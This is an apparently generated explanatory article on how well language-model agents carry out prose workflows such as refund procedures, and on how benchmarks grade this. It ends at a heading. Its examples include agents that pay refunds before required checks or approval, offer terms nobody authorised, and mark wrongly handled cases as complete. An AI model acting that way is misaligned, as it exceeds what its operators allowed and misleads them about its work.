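# How reliably language models carry out multi-step workflows written in prose

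## What a prose workflow is and how a model runs it

A prose workflow is a procedure in ordinary language that a language model reads and carries out itself. Organisations have long written such procedures for their staff, usually as standard operating procedures (SOPs), for tasks such as handling a complaint or restarting a server. Since about 2025 they have also been giving them to AI agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop, so that it can act (query a database, send a message, edit a file) and read the result before acting again. The older way to automate the same work is orchestration code, a conventional program that determines which step runs next and calls a language model only within individual steps, if at all. A prose workflow has no such program, so the model itself has to follow the order of steps given in the text.

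Consider a shop that gives an agent this procedure for refunds:

1. Look up the order.
2. Check whether the order has a fraud flag.
3. If the refund exceeds $500 or the order has a fraud flag, get a manager's approval.
4. Pay the refund.
5. Notify the customer.
6. Log the case.

A $40 refund goes straight from step 2 to step 4 on an ordinary order, but needs a manager if the order is flagged. A $620 refund needs a manager even without a flag. The payment is hard to reverse. Logging comes last, when the customer already has the money and nobody is waiting.

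### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs, and presents it as the core of every agent. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles a prompt. For the refund agent, the prompt would hold general instructions, the workflow text, the customer's request and a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted parameters.

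The model reads all this and produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with named arguments. The first call in a refund case might be `look_up_order(order_id="A-1042")`. The model only writes the request. The harness runs the function, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user, which ends the turn.

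That stopping rule matters for procedures because the basic loop doesn't check that all six steps have happened. If an agent pays the refund and then writes "Your money is on its way", its turn ends normally even though it hasn't logged the case.

Codex also sends the whole history again with every request, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The model infers from this history how far the work has got. The history's length is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that one call can take in and produce. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. This step, called compaction, can remove details the agent still needs.

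### What a program has and the prose lacks

A programmer might write the refund procedure like this:

```
order = look_up_order(order_id)
flagged = has_fraud_flag(order)
if order.refund_amount > 500 or flagged:
    if not manager_approves(order):
        stop()
pay_refund(order)
notify_customer(order)
log_case(order)
```

While this program runs, the computer stores its position, and execution cannot reach the payment line without passing the test above it. The prose version has no stored position, so at every call the model infers from the history which step comes next. Unless permission settings restrict it, the payment tool is in the model's list from the start, before the model has looked anything up. Codex offers a tool for updating a written plan, but the model decides when to use it, and the plan is then just more text in the prompt. *COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) describes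 this arrangement as leaving the model in control of both the choice of procedure and the execution of each step. The paper's own system gives the choice of procedure to a controller, which is code that holds the current position.

The branch also differs, because a computer evaluates the `if` line from stored values and gets the same answer every time, while an agent has to read a sentence and apply it. The agent can misread the condition. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a workflow for referring patients, in which a patient qualifies for complex care after a high risk score *or* a recent acute episode, but the agent reads the "or" as "and". In the refund procedure, the same mistake would send the flagged $40 order straight to payment.

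The program also stores the order record in a variable, `order`, and the payment line reads the amount from it. The prose version doesn't link step 4 to any particular earlier result. Xu and colleagues compare this to a program that keeps all its intermediate results in global variables, where any later line can read them but nothing marks the dependency. In their referral case, the agent follows the doctor's letter, which asks for chronic care, and misses a note about a recent heart-failure episode that should have determined the referral. A refund agent could make the same kind of mistake if the customer has written $620 and the order record has $480, because both figures are in the prompt when the model fills in the amount. Xu and colleagues use the two referral errors to illustrate how a run can go wrong, so these examples don't show how often such errors happen.

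The programmer also had to decide what happens when the manager refuses. In this program, the run stops without a log entry. The six-line prose version doesn't cover this case, so the model will have to decide what to do during the run. Such gaps are common, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, attributes much unexpected agent behaviour to ambiguous instructions that the agent has to complete by itself.

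### Three formats in use

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* that a tool definition describes what a function does, but not when to call it, in what order, or what to do if it fails. Without written guidance, the model has to work this out again for every task. Several companies now offer a standard way to write this guidance.

**Skills.** A skill is a folder with an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic developed the format for its Claude models and published it as an open standard in December 2025. The file opens with a short header in YAML, a plain-text notation for settings, and continues in Markdown, which is ordinary text with light formatting. For the refund procedure it could begin:

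```
---
name: customer-refund
description: Steps for refunding an order. Use when a
  customer asks for money back.
---
```

The six steps would go below the second dashed line. Agent Skills' *Specification* doesn't restrict the form of this part, but it recommends step-by-step instructions and a length under 5,000 tokens. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how skills load in stages. At the start, the prompt contains only the user's message and the name and description of each installed skill. If the model judges that a skill fits the request, it makes a tool call to read the full file, and may then open other files that the first one refers to. The refund procedure therefore enters the context window as a tool result. If the model doesn't recognise "this arrived broken, what can you do?"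 as a refund request, it won't load the six steps.

**Strands Agent SOPs.** This format came out of Amazon, and AWS dates its introduction to late 2025. An Agent SOP is a Markdown file with an overview, a list of parameters and numbered steps, and each step carries constraints built on the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY. The words have fixed meanings from RFC 2119, a document that internet engineers use to separate absolute requirements from recommendations and options. Step 3 of the refund procedure might look like this:

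```
### 3. Approval
Obtain approval where the refund requires it.

**Constraints:**
- If the amount exceeds $500 or the order has a fraud
  flag, You MUST ask a manager for approval
- You MUST NOT pay before the manager agrees, because
  the shop cannot recall a payment
```

The reason attached to the prohibition is part of the format. skills.sh's *Agent SOP Author*, a skill for writing such files, requires a reason for every negative constraint and has the writer run a script that checks the file's structure after each change. The script plays no part when an agent later carries out the workflow, so MUST is then just another word in the prompt, although a less ambiguous one than most.

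**GitHub Agentic Workflows.** GitHub has long run automated jobs on software repositories through a service called Actions, which developers configure in YAML. In June 2026 it opened a public preview of a version for prose. GitHub (2026) describes it as a system in which people define their automation in Markdown files and the product compiles these into standard Actions YAML. A small workflow, modelled on GitHub's own example, could read:

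```
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions: read-all
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
---
# Missing details
Read the new issue. If it lacks steps to reproduce the
fault, post a comment asking for them. Otherwise do nothing.
```

According to GitHub's *About Workflows*, the compiler embeds the header in the finished job file, and the job loads the Markdown body at run time. The header therefore becomes a conventional job, which fixes the event that starts the run, gives the agent read-only access, and limits its writing to the listed outputs, in this case a comment. The "if" and "otherwise" in the body stay prose. GitHub's *Markdown*, the guide to writing these bodies, suggests numbered lists for multi-step processes and conditional statements for decisions, and says authors can edit the body on the website without recompiling. An agent cannot push code to the repository if the header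 gives it no such output, but it can still post its comment on the wrong issue or skip a step.

### What people put in these files

Many instruction files for agents are collections of tips or facts about a code base, with no steps for an agent to skip. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how many contain a real procedure. They collected 18,463 skills from the public registry skills.sh and another 23,199 that developers kept in their own GitHub repositories. They then sampled 180 of the software engineering skills, ten from each of 18 areas of the field, and sorted their contents by hand.

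The researchers found sequencing or branching in 68% of the 180 skills. This was often a numbered sequence from start to finish, and many skills added conditions for different situations. One skill, for repairing tests that fail at random, has the agent find the root cause, apply a fix and confirm it over several runs before calling the job done. Instructions about dealing with the user appeared in 63% of the sample, often requiring the agent to ask for consent before a consequential action, such as merging code or deleting a branch. Prohibitions and other hard constraints appeared in 45%.

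The sample has equal numbers of skills from every area, while the real population leans heavily towards writing code, so 68% is not an estimate for all skills. The category also includes both sequencing and branching, so a skill with five steps in a row and no condition counts in full. Even so, the refund procedure looks ordinary beside these files, and rather short. The median skill in the registry had 1,678 tokens and 19 headings. Few skills come with their own code, with a scripts folder in 14% of those in the registry and 8% of the privately kept ones. The procedures also tend to grow. Among 256 locally written skills that developers had since revised, 38% had changes to the workflow itself, mostly extra steps.

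Zhou and colleagues list one platform, SkillsMP, with more than 700,000 skills. Such totals are a poor guide to how much the skills are used because, as Gao and colleagues observe, some platforms gather files automatically from public repositories.

### The arguments for prose and for code

The people who know a procedure best are often not programmers. Xu and colleagues give this as the attraction of the format: clinicians, analysts and operations specialists can set down how the work should go, and others can share and reuse the file. Anthropic likens writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Wang and colleagues add that most real instructions already exist as free-form documents for human readers, so that any system which demands a formal notation imposes the cost of translating them and of maintaining the translation. (Both research groups build compilers that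 do the translating.)

The other argument is that an agent that directs itself can adapt to input nobody foresaw, whereas a workflow in code needs hundreds of new lines for every new behaviour. Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs* makes this argument, but concedes that such an agent is hard to steer to the same goal every time and that models differ in how precisely they follow instructions. Agent SOPs are meant to be a middle ground, which the article calls "determin-ish-tic". As evidence, it reports that teams at Amazon use thousands of these SOPs for code review, incident response and other work. That is good evidence that people find the files easy to write and worth having, but it doesn't show how often an agent completes every step in one.

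Will Larson argues from experience for using code in *Building an internal agent*, an account of the agent system at his company, Imprint. He wanted to mark messages in a chat channel once the code changes they linked to had been merged, so that colleagues would not open them needlessly. His prose workflow had four steps: fetch the last ten messages, extract the link from each, look up its status, and add a "merged" emoji where appropriate. It worked well, but the agent sometimes put the emoji on changes that were still waiting for review, and then nobody reviewed them. Even occasional errors defeated the purpose, because the mark was useful only if people could trust it. Larson gives no error rate, and this is one workflow at one firm. But the task required no judgement, and he concludes that for problems like this software is "simpler, cheaper, and faster".

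Vendors of prose formats acknowledge some of the drawbacks. Anthropic notes that sorting a list by generating tokens costs far more than running a sorting algorithm, and that many applications need reliability that only code provides, so it lets authors include scripts in skills. In a notice listed with *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max*, GitHub warns that agentic workflows that run on every proposed code change "can quietly accumulate large API bills".

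Larson's team starts every workflow as a prompt, and the engineers rewrite it as a script if it proves too slow or too unreliable. The script has the same tools as the agent and can call a model for the parts that need one. Claude Code, a coding agent, can almost always produce the script from the prompt at the first attempt, which somewhat weakens the argument that prose is easier to write. But engineers still review Larson's scripts, and a clinic or a shop may have no engineers. The argument that prose handles surprises better is harder to answer. Suppose a customer wants half the money back and a replacement for the broken part. The eight lines of refund code can't handle that request. An agent with the prose version may work out something sensible, but it may also offer terms that the shop has never agreed to.

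## What counts as following a workflow, and how it is measured

Wang and colleagues define faithfulness by what a workflow permits. A trace is the ordered record of a run: the request, each action the agent took and each result that came back. A workflow W and an input I together permit a set of traces, written T(W, I), and a run is faithful if and only if its trace belongs to that set. For example, an agent that offers half a refund and a spare part has followed the shop's procedure only if the procedure permits that offer.

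For a $40 refund on an ordinary order, the set of permitted traces contains "look up, check, pay, notify, log". If the order has a fraud flag, that trace is no longer permitted, and the permitted one includes a manager's approval before the payment. The set may contain several traces, because a workflow can allow alternative routes or equivalent actions. The definition also assumes that the tools do what the agent asks and return accurate results, so any departure from the permitted traces is counted as the agent's error.

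Nobody has a list of the permitted traces for a procedure written in prose. The numbering suggests that the agent must notify the customer before it logs the case, but nothing depends on the order, so it is unclear whether the reverse is permitted. The procedure also has no step for a refund that the manager refuses, so the set of permitted traces is undefined in that case. Anyone who builds a test has to decide how to treat such cases, and each grading method below approximates T(W, I).

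### Wrong path and wrong step

Wang and colleagues divide unfaithful runs into two groups. In trace misalignment, the agent takes a path the workflow doesn't allow, for example by skipping the fraud check, paying before the manager answers, or sending a flagged order down the branch for ordinary ones. In execution misalignment, the agent reaches the right step but carries it out wrongly, for example by paying $620 when the order record shows $480, or by inventing an order number to look up.

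One error can lead to the other. Suppose the agent checks the wrong order for a fraud flag, finds none and pays. The mistake happened in step 2, but it shows up as a missing approval at step 3. If each run can have only one label, the grader has to choose between the two errors.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a language model, GLM-5.1, to choose the label. It examined only runs that had failed the benchmark's test, so the resulting rates leave out every run that skipped a step and still passed. GLM-5.1 was also one of the five models whose failures it labelled.

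### Grading the result or the path

Suppose a customer requests a $120 refund on an order without a fraud flag. The agent looks up the order, issues the refund, notifies the customer and logs the case, but never checks for a flag. A final-state grader compares the shop's records after the run with those a correct run would leave. Checking for a flag doesn't change the records, so the two sets match and the run passes. A trace grader examines the agent's calls and fails the run because no fraud check came before the refund.

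The trace grade is more useful for predicting how the agent will handle the shop's next hundred refunds. The agent reached the right result only because this order wasn't flagged, and the same behaviour would refund a flagged order without approval. But final-state grading often takes less work, and it doesn't mark an agent down for finding another acceptable route.

A rubric, which is a list of separate criteria, can also cover things that must not happen. The table applies simple versions of three graders to three $120 refunds. The final-state grader checks only the records of the refund being graded. The sequence grader checks that the five tool names appear in the right order. The rubric includes the final-state check and also requires that nothing else was changed.

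| What the agent does | Final state | Sequence of actions | Rubric with forbidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the fraud check on a clean order | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Completes every step, then cancels another of the customer's orders | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Completes every step, but pays $210 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) applies such a rubric to 65 office tasks, each with its own company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Of its criteria, 592 require an outcome and 232 forbid one, and code checks all of them. In one task, the agent must book three exit interviews in a calendar that already has 283 events. One criterion requires exactly 286 events at the end, so a run fails if the agent deletes a meeting or adds an unrequested one.

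These criteria cover the final files, messages and tickets, but not the list of calls. For example, in one pharmacy task, the handbook forbids sending an insurer a request that relies on lab results more than six months old, and the result on file was a day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the lab report, and failed. If the result had been a week newer, the agent could have met the same criteria without reading the report.

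Panavas and colleagues count a run as a success only if it meets every criterion. This is a strict pass rate: the share of runs in which every required action occurred and no forbidden one did. It is a harsh measure. When they tolerated one failed criterion per run, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting rose from 21.9% to roughly 46% (June 2026). But the missed criterion was frequently an approval or a hold, so the gentler score isn't obviously the fairer one. (Neither score tells a shop whether the same case would succeed several times in a row, which is what a measure called pass^k is for.)

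### Finished and correct

Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *SOP-Bench*, also grade by result, but they separate finishing a task from getting it right. Their benchmark has more than 2,000 tasks based on business procedures, and it reports three rates:

- The execution completion rate is the number of tasks that the agent marks as complete, divided by all tasks.
- The conditional task success rate is the number of correct tasks, divided by the number marked complete.
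- The task success rate is the number of correct tasks, divided by all tasks. It equals the product of the other two.

Take two agents with ten refund cases each:

| | Marked complete | Correct | Completion | Conditional success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 6 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Agent B | 10 | 6 | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Both agents have a task success rate of 60%. Agent A leaves four cases open, and a colleague can pick them up. Agent B closes four cases wrongly, and the shop may not find out until a customer complains.

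The published results resemble agent B's. When Claude 4 Opus, a model from 2025, called tools directly, it marked nearly every task complete and got 68% right on average. In a setup that alternates written reasoning with tool calls, it finished every task in a procedure for verifying businesses but got 31% right. A completion rate alone is therefore almost no evidence that an agent followed a procedure.

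The task success rate is better, but it still measures only the result. The final output counts as correct if it matches a stored answer, and none of the three rates reflects the steps the agent took, although the test software records its tool calls. One procedure, for detecting abuse of a referral scheme, ends in one of three decisions. If these were equally common, an agent that ignored the procedure and guessed would be right a third of the time. Nandi and colleagues call for further measures of planning and tool use.

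### Checking a trace with rules

A program can grade the agent's path if someone writes the procedure as rules. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) bases its rules on linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, such as "a citation must eventually follow every search". It represents a trace as a numbered list of tool calls with their arguments and results. The rule `Before(a, b)` holds if the first call to tool a precedes the first call to tool b, and fails if either call is missing. `BranchCalled(a, b)` holds if the agent used tool a and never used tool b, which tests whether it took the right branch. Other rules count calls or compare arguments.

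Each rule carries a weight, and the compliance score is 1 minus the share of the total weight that belongs to broken rules. For the $120 refund, with the weights that Elkoussy and Perez give to each type of rule, a small set could be:

```
InOrder(look_up_order, check_fraud_flag, pay_refund,
        notify_customer, log_case)          weight 4
Before(check_fraud_flag, pay_refund)        weight 3
CalledN(check_fraud_flag, 1, =)             weight 3
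CalledN(pay_refund, 1, =)                   weight 3
exact arguments: pay_refund(amount=120)     weight 1
```

Skipping the fraud check breaks the first three rules, which carry 10 of the 14 points, so the run scores 1 − 10/14 = 0.29. A run that takes every step in order but pays $210 breaks only the last rule and scores 0.93. A shop that lost $90 on the second run may well consider it the worse one. Elkoussy and Perez have good reason to give exact arguments a low weight, since their test tasks are chains of arithmetic in which one early slip makes every later number wrong. The logic doesn't determine the weights, as they also point out, so a compliance score depends on someone's judgment of which errors matter.

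A program applies the rules identically every time, but the rules can be wrong. To require approval for a $620 refund, a shop might write `Before(ask_manager, pay_refund)`. If the manager refuses and the agent correctly pays nothing, the run is marked as a failure because the second call never occurs. The shop needs a rule that passes if the agent either pays nothing or asks before paying. That rule doesn't check whether the manager agreed, so the shop needs another one for that. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that they haven't studied how errors in the rules affect the scores, and that real deployments would need domain experts to write the rules.

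Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark derives its rules from one reference run per task, so the rules can exclude some permitted traces. This matters when a model's compliance score and its accuracy disagree. In mid-2026 tests without rule enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but had a mean compliance score of only 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B was right in 43% of runs and scored 0.87. Some of DeepSeek's violations may have been harmless. Elkoussy and Perez describe models that send several calls in one batch although the procedure puts them in sequence, and the benchmark's arithmetic tools return the same result for the same arguments at any time. The same batching could do harm if one of the calls made a payment.

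### Grading with a model judge

Many instructions don't correspond to a tool call. A simple rule can't be used to judge whether an agent explained a delay politely or summarised a risk fairly, so researchers often have a second language model read the trace and grade it. In *SIGIL*, Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) do this for 11 public skills in areas such as data privacy and clinical reporting, to test their system for turning skills into programs.

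GPT-5 drafted a list of requirements and ordering constraints from each skill, and domain experts corrected the drafts. GPT-5 then judged each run against the list. Skill Adherence is the share of applicable requirements that the run satisfied. If an agent breaks an ordering constraint, it fails every requirement attached to that constraint. If it takes a forbidden action, it fails the matching prohibition. An agent that takes the wrong branch is still scored on the requirements of the right one.

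The $120 refund needs no approval, so five requirements apply to it. Skipping the fraud check fails one of them. If the list also requires the check to come before the payment, the payment fails too, and the run gets 60% for Skill Adherence. The same run passes a final-state grader and gets 0.29 under the rules above, so scores from benchmarks that grade differently can't be compared directly.

### How often the grader is wrong

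The experts corrected the requirements, but Dantanarayana and colleagues report no comparison between GPT-5's verdicts and human ones. Other researchers have compared their own judges with humans, with mixed results. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, found that judge and human verdicts agreed on 95.7% of criteria across 100 runs. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports agreement on 41 of 50 checks of individual steps and 43 of 50 final verdicts.

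How well a model judge performs seems to depend a good deal on what it has to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model judges with the majority label from three people on each of 200 cases from coding agents. The judges did well on narrow matters, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled with instruction following, which required them to track every action through a long log and work out the combined effect. Deciding whether an agent followed a workflow is a similar task. According to *BabelJudge* (2026), judges may also prefer the longer of two runs, overlook a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or miss a wrong argument.

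Detailed notes on what a correct run contains appear to help the judge. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 when the judge has such notes, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement. These values are high, but the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is useful because raw agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is. Elkoussy and Perez compared a judge with a rule on runs in which agents answered questions about code. The rule tested whether every name, path and number in an answer had appeared in a tool result, and the judge decided whether the trace supported every claim. The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6% of runs, but the rule approved 20.9% of answers and the judge only 6.4%. Two graders approving answers at random at those rates would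 agree about 75% of the time, so kappa was only 0.09. This doesn't show that the judge was wrong, since the rule also approves any refusal to answer that contains nothing to check.

Small error rates add up under strict grading. Suppose a judge errs on 4.3% of criteria, the rate in *iPrefBench* if the human labels are right, and a run has twelve criteria. If the errors are independent, about 40% of runs will contain at least one wrong verdict, and one can turn a pass into a fail. Panavas and colleagues avoid this problem by grading with code, but this limits them to testing what code can check.

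The answer key can also be wrong. Panavas and colleagues ran models on their tasks repeatedly and revised criteria that a correct reading of the handbook could not satisfy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated SOP-Bench's data, including the expected outputs, and human experts validated it. The benchmark's procedures are deliberately ambiguous in places, but each task has only one stored answer, so an agent that chooses another defensible reading is marked wrong.

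A failed grade may also reflect poor judgement about the subject matter. One of the skills in the SIGIL tests has the agent decide whether data contains protected health information and, if so, confirm that a legal agreement is in place before sending it to another company. An agent that wrongly decides a patient's record contains no such information will skip the confirmation. The judge will then fail the affected requirements, even though the agent followed the procedure as it applied to its own reading of the record. SOP-Bench has the same problem with content moderation, where Claude 4 Opus got about a third of cases right. In the other cases, the agent may have skipped a step, or it may have taken every step and misjudged the post. The fraud flag in the refund procedure is easier to grade because the shop's database already holds the answer.

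## Carrying out the steps: omissions, order and tool arguments

Suppose the refund agent has reached step 4 for a $480 order. To pay the refund correctly, it has to notice that the payment is due, confirm that the conditions for it hold, choose the payment tool, copy the amount from the order record, and read the response to see whether the money went out. Each of these can fail in its own way:

| What the agent has to do | Typical error | In the refund procedure |
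|---|---|---|
| Notice that a step is due | Skips the step or ends the run early | The customer has the money, but the case isn't logged |
| Confirm the preconditions | Acts too soon | The payment goes out before the fraud check |
| Choose the tool | Calls the wrong one | The customer gets store credit |
| Fill in the arguments | Uses a wrong or invented value | The agent pays the $620 from the customer's message |
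| Read the answer | Misses what the tool returned | The agent pays a second time because it overlooked the confirmation |

No benchmark measures all five separately, and several record only whether the whole run succeeded. But their tasks stress different parts of a step, so the results can still show where agents have trouble.

### Noticing that a step is due

An agent's turn ends when the model writes a message instead of a tool call, so the easiest way for the model to omit steps is to finish too soon. In *Beyond State Machines*, Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether an agent could run mobile network procedures from a description, since engineers normally write them as scripts. They found that finishing too soon was the most common failure in long procedures.

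Their first test procedure gives a device an internet address. The agent authorises the device, checks whether it already has a fixed address, requests a new one if it doesn't, and records the result. The test device had a fixed address, so a correct run consisted of exactly three calls. The researchers supplied the procedure in four ways:

- in the agent's standing instructions
- in a database, from which the agent had to fetch it, much as it would load a skill
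- in the request itself, with the tools listed in order
- as code inside a single tool, which the agent only had to call once.

Four Qwen models each ran the task 50 times with each version, which makes 800 runs. A run counted as correct only if its calls matched the expected sequence exactly. Garigipati and colleagues sorted the failures into five classes:

- **Wrong tool:** the agent calls a tool that doesn't belong to the procedure, invents a tool name, or passes wrong arguments.
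- **Duplicate tool:** the agent repeats a call without getting any further.
- **Premature stop:** every call is right, but the run ends before the last step.
- **Wrong order:** the agent makes all the required calls in a different sequence.
- **No tool calls:** the agent only writes a message.

These classes don't obviously cover an agent that skips a step in the middle and carries on. A refund agent that goes straight from looking up the order to paying has neither stopped early nor made all the required calls in a different order.

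The three larger models did well on the three-call procedure, while the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, often failed. No model made the right calls in the wrong order or invented a tool name in any of the 800 runs. The single-tool version produced the fewest errors and was the fastest. Fetching the procedure from a database was the slowest because it took an extra model call.

Three calls are a weak test, so Garigipati and colleagues then tried procedures of 5 to 50 steps, with 30 runs per model at each length. The agent had 100 tools, each returning one measurement for a region of the network, and the procedure specified which ones to call and in what order. The success rates of the 9-billion and 35-billion-parameter models had fallen sharply by 20 steps, and the larger model's rate fell faster. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has advanced tool-calling ability, was nearly perfect up to 30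 steps but much less reliable by 50. For all three models, most failures in long procedures occurred because the model stopped before finishing.

A small risk at each step adds up over a long procedure. An agent with a 1% chance of stopping too early at every step would complete about 82% of 20-step procedures and 60% of 50-step ones. Qwen3-Coder-Next was almost perfect at 30 steps but did not do well at 50. With a constant risk at each step, it should still have done well at 50, so its risk of stopping apparently increased as the run got longer.

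The number of steps is only part of what makes a procedure hard. Nandi and colleagues tested agents on a procedure for detecting referral abuse with 28 sequential steps, and the agents got 84% of its tasks right on average. On a procedure for annotating driving videos with 8 steps, they averaged 28%. The video procedure also has a longer text, 26 tools instead of 6, and a different subject, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the lower score. It does suggest that a shop shouldn't judge the risk by counting the steps in its procedure.

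In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked four models for their current position during a procedure, to test whether agents omit steps because they lose track of where they are. All four identified the right step every time, including two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. But when software showed these two models only the active part of the procedure, they made more unnecessary tool calls after the main action had already succeeded. It appears that a model can state its position correctly when asked but fail to act on it otherwise. The procedures were in pseudo-code, so the result may not carry over fully to ordinary prose.

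### Checking before acting

SOPBench, which is unrelated to Amazon's SOP-Bench, tests whether agents make required checks before they act, such as confirming that a bank account holds enough money before making a transfer.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, the benchmark's first version, wrote each procedure twice. The agent gets a description in prose, and a program holds the same rules as code. To pass a case, the agent must meet three requirements:

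- It never performs a service, such as a transfer, while one of the conditions for it is unmet.
- It leaves the database in the same state as the program does.
- It makes the required checks before performing the service.

For the last requirement, the grader uses a directed graph whose nodes are actions and whose edges link each action to the checks that must come before it. The grader therefore catches an agent that takes the right action but skips a required check, like the one that paid the $120 refund without looking for a fraud flag.

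Li and colleagues generated cases by varying which conditions hold. For example, a customer who wants to book a driving test must be at least 16, be eligible for the test and ask for a valid time slot. The agent should make the booking if all three conditions hold and decline otherwise.

The first results, from March 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. Across 663 tasks in five domains, GPT-4o passed 69%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. The researchers tested OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, only in the healthcare domain, where it passed 92% of tasks and GPT-4o passed 74%. In June 2025, *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) expanded the test to seven domains and more than 900 cases. Reasoning models such as o4-mini-high again did best, while other powerful models passed only 30–50%.

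Yu and colleagues provide newer scores, from July 2026, for six models that were given the benchmark's official prose for the bank domain and graded with its official evaluator. Qwen3.7-Plus passed 85.6% of 125 cases, two smaller Qwen3.6 models about 80%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 70.4%, Qwen2.5-7B 65.6% and GPT-4o-mini 60.8%. None of the six is a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these results don't show the best agents could do in 2026.

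These scores also can't be compared directly with the older ones. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, Qwen2.5-7B passes 5.2% of the full set of cases. Yu and colleagues attribute its much higher score in their test to their harness, but they also used a different simulated customer and left out nine cases that no earlier model had passed, some of which were impossible because of faults in the simulator. Dropping nine cases cannot account for a gap of 60 percentage points. When an agent fails most of a benchmark, it may therefore be partly because of the software around the model.

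The wording of the procedure matters too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly handled 29 of the 39 cases in which it should have performed the service and 59 of the 86 in which it should have refused. According to Yu and colleagues, the official prose doesn't clearly separate what must be true from how to verify it. A rule such as "the username must exist" leaves the agent to work out which tool can check this, and that tool may require the customer to log in first.

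Yu and colleagues rewrote the official procedures, still in prose, to set out each check, the tool for it and any login it needs, in order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate rose from 70.4% to 88.0%. It passed 27 cases that it had failed with the official text, and failed 5 that it had passed. Adding only the list of tools to the official text raised the rate to 76.8%, an increase that could be due to chance. Putting the checks in a usable order apparently helped the model more than the extra information did. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 2.4 points from the rewrite, which could also be due to chance.

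A company would find this rewrite harder to produce, because Yu and colleagues generated it from the benchmark's machine-readable rules, which a typical SOP lacks. Nandi and colleagues give an example from a real patient registration procedure, in which staff must verify the patient's insurance in both step 4 and step 6, with no explanation of how to do it or why it has to happen twice. Experienced staff may know, but an agent can reasonably conclude that it has already done step 6.

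### Choosing the tool and the next action

An agent that has the right procedure may still take the wrong next action. Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues tested choosing the procedure and choosing the action separately in *TOD-ProcBench*, a 2025 customer service benchmark. They used conversations between people playing customers and shop staff, and derived written instructions for 55 kinds of request, such as returning a jacket in the wrong size. They cut each conversation off after every customer message to create 6,953 test items. The model had to pick the instruction that applied and choose the next action from a list of 30, or decide that no action remained.

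Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of six models, found the right instruction in 82.7% of items but got the action right too in only 39.5%. When it found the right instruction, it still chose the wrong action more than half the time. Qwen3-14B got both right in 16% of items from the first third of a conversation and 53% of those from the last third, when the history contained more clues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got both right in around 40% of items throughout the conversation.

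These scores probably make the models look worse than they were. The benchmark accepts only the action the human agent took next, and some of the 30 actions are hard to tell apart. For example, "verify identity" requires a name, an account number and an order number, while "validate purchase" requires a username, an email address and an order number. A model that asks for these details in a different sequence may do no harm, but the benchmark still marks it wrong.

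Ghazarian and colleagues also had the models write the next reply to the customer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with the instructions in 95.3% of cases, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself. In a separate test with equal numbers of compliant and non-compliant replies, it classified only 76% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also tended to write long replies because they had trouble choosing a single next action. A reply that covers several possible actions can look compliant, but a tool call must specify one.

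Choosing the right tool gets harder as the list of tools grows. Nandi and colleagues tested this with the video annotation procedure, which needs 6 tools but normally comes with 20 others that do similar things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 20.8% of tasks right with all 26 tools and 37% right with only the 6 it needed. The text of the procedure was the same, so the extra tools must have caused much of the difference. A shop can easily apply this by giving its refund agent only the tools that refunds require. But nearly two-thirds of the tasks still failed with the short list, so wrong tool choices were far from the only problem.

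Accuracy on the rest of SOP-Bench varied widely by procedure. In the 2026 version, which has 2,411 tasks from 12 business domains, Claude 4.1 Opus got every patient intake task right, but no combination of model and agent scored above 58% on verifying businesses. Newer models weren't consistently better. In the setup that alternates written reasoning with tool calls, Claude 4 Opus averaged 72.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 68.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 63.3%.

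All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Wizwand's *Instruction-following and procedural reasoning on SOP-Bench*, a third-party list of scores, has April 2026 results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 of 100% in two harnesses and 85% in a third, Claude Code. These would be a large improvement if they held for the whole benchmark. But every score in the list is a multiple of five, as would happen if the test had only 20 tasks, so the scores are weak evidence for the other 2,391 tasks.

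### Filling in the arguments

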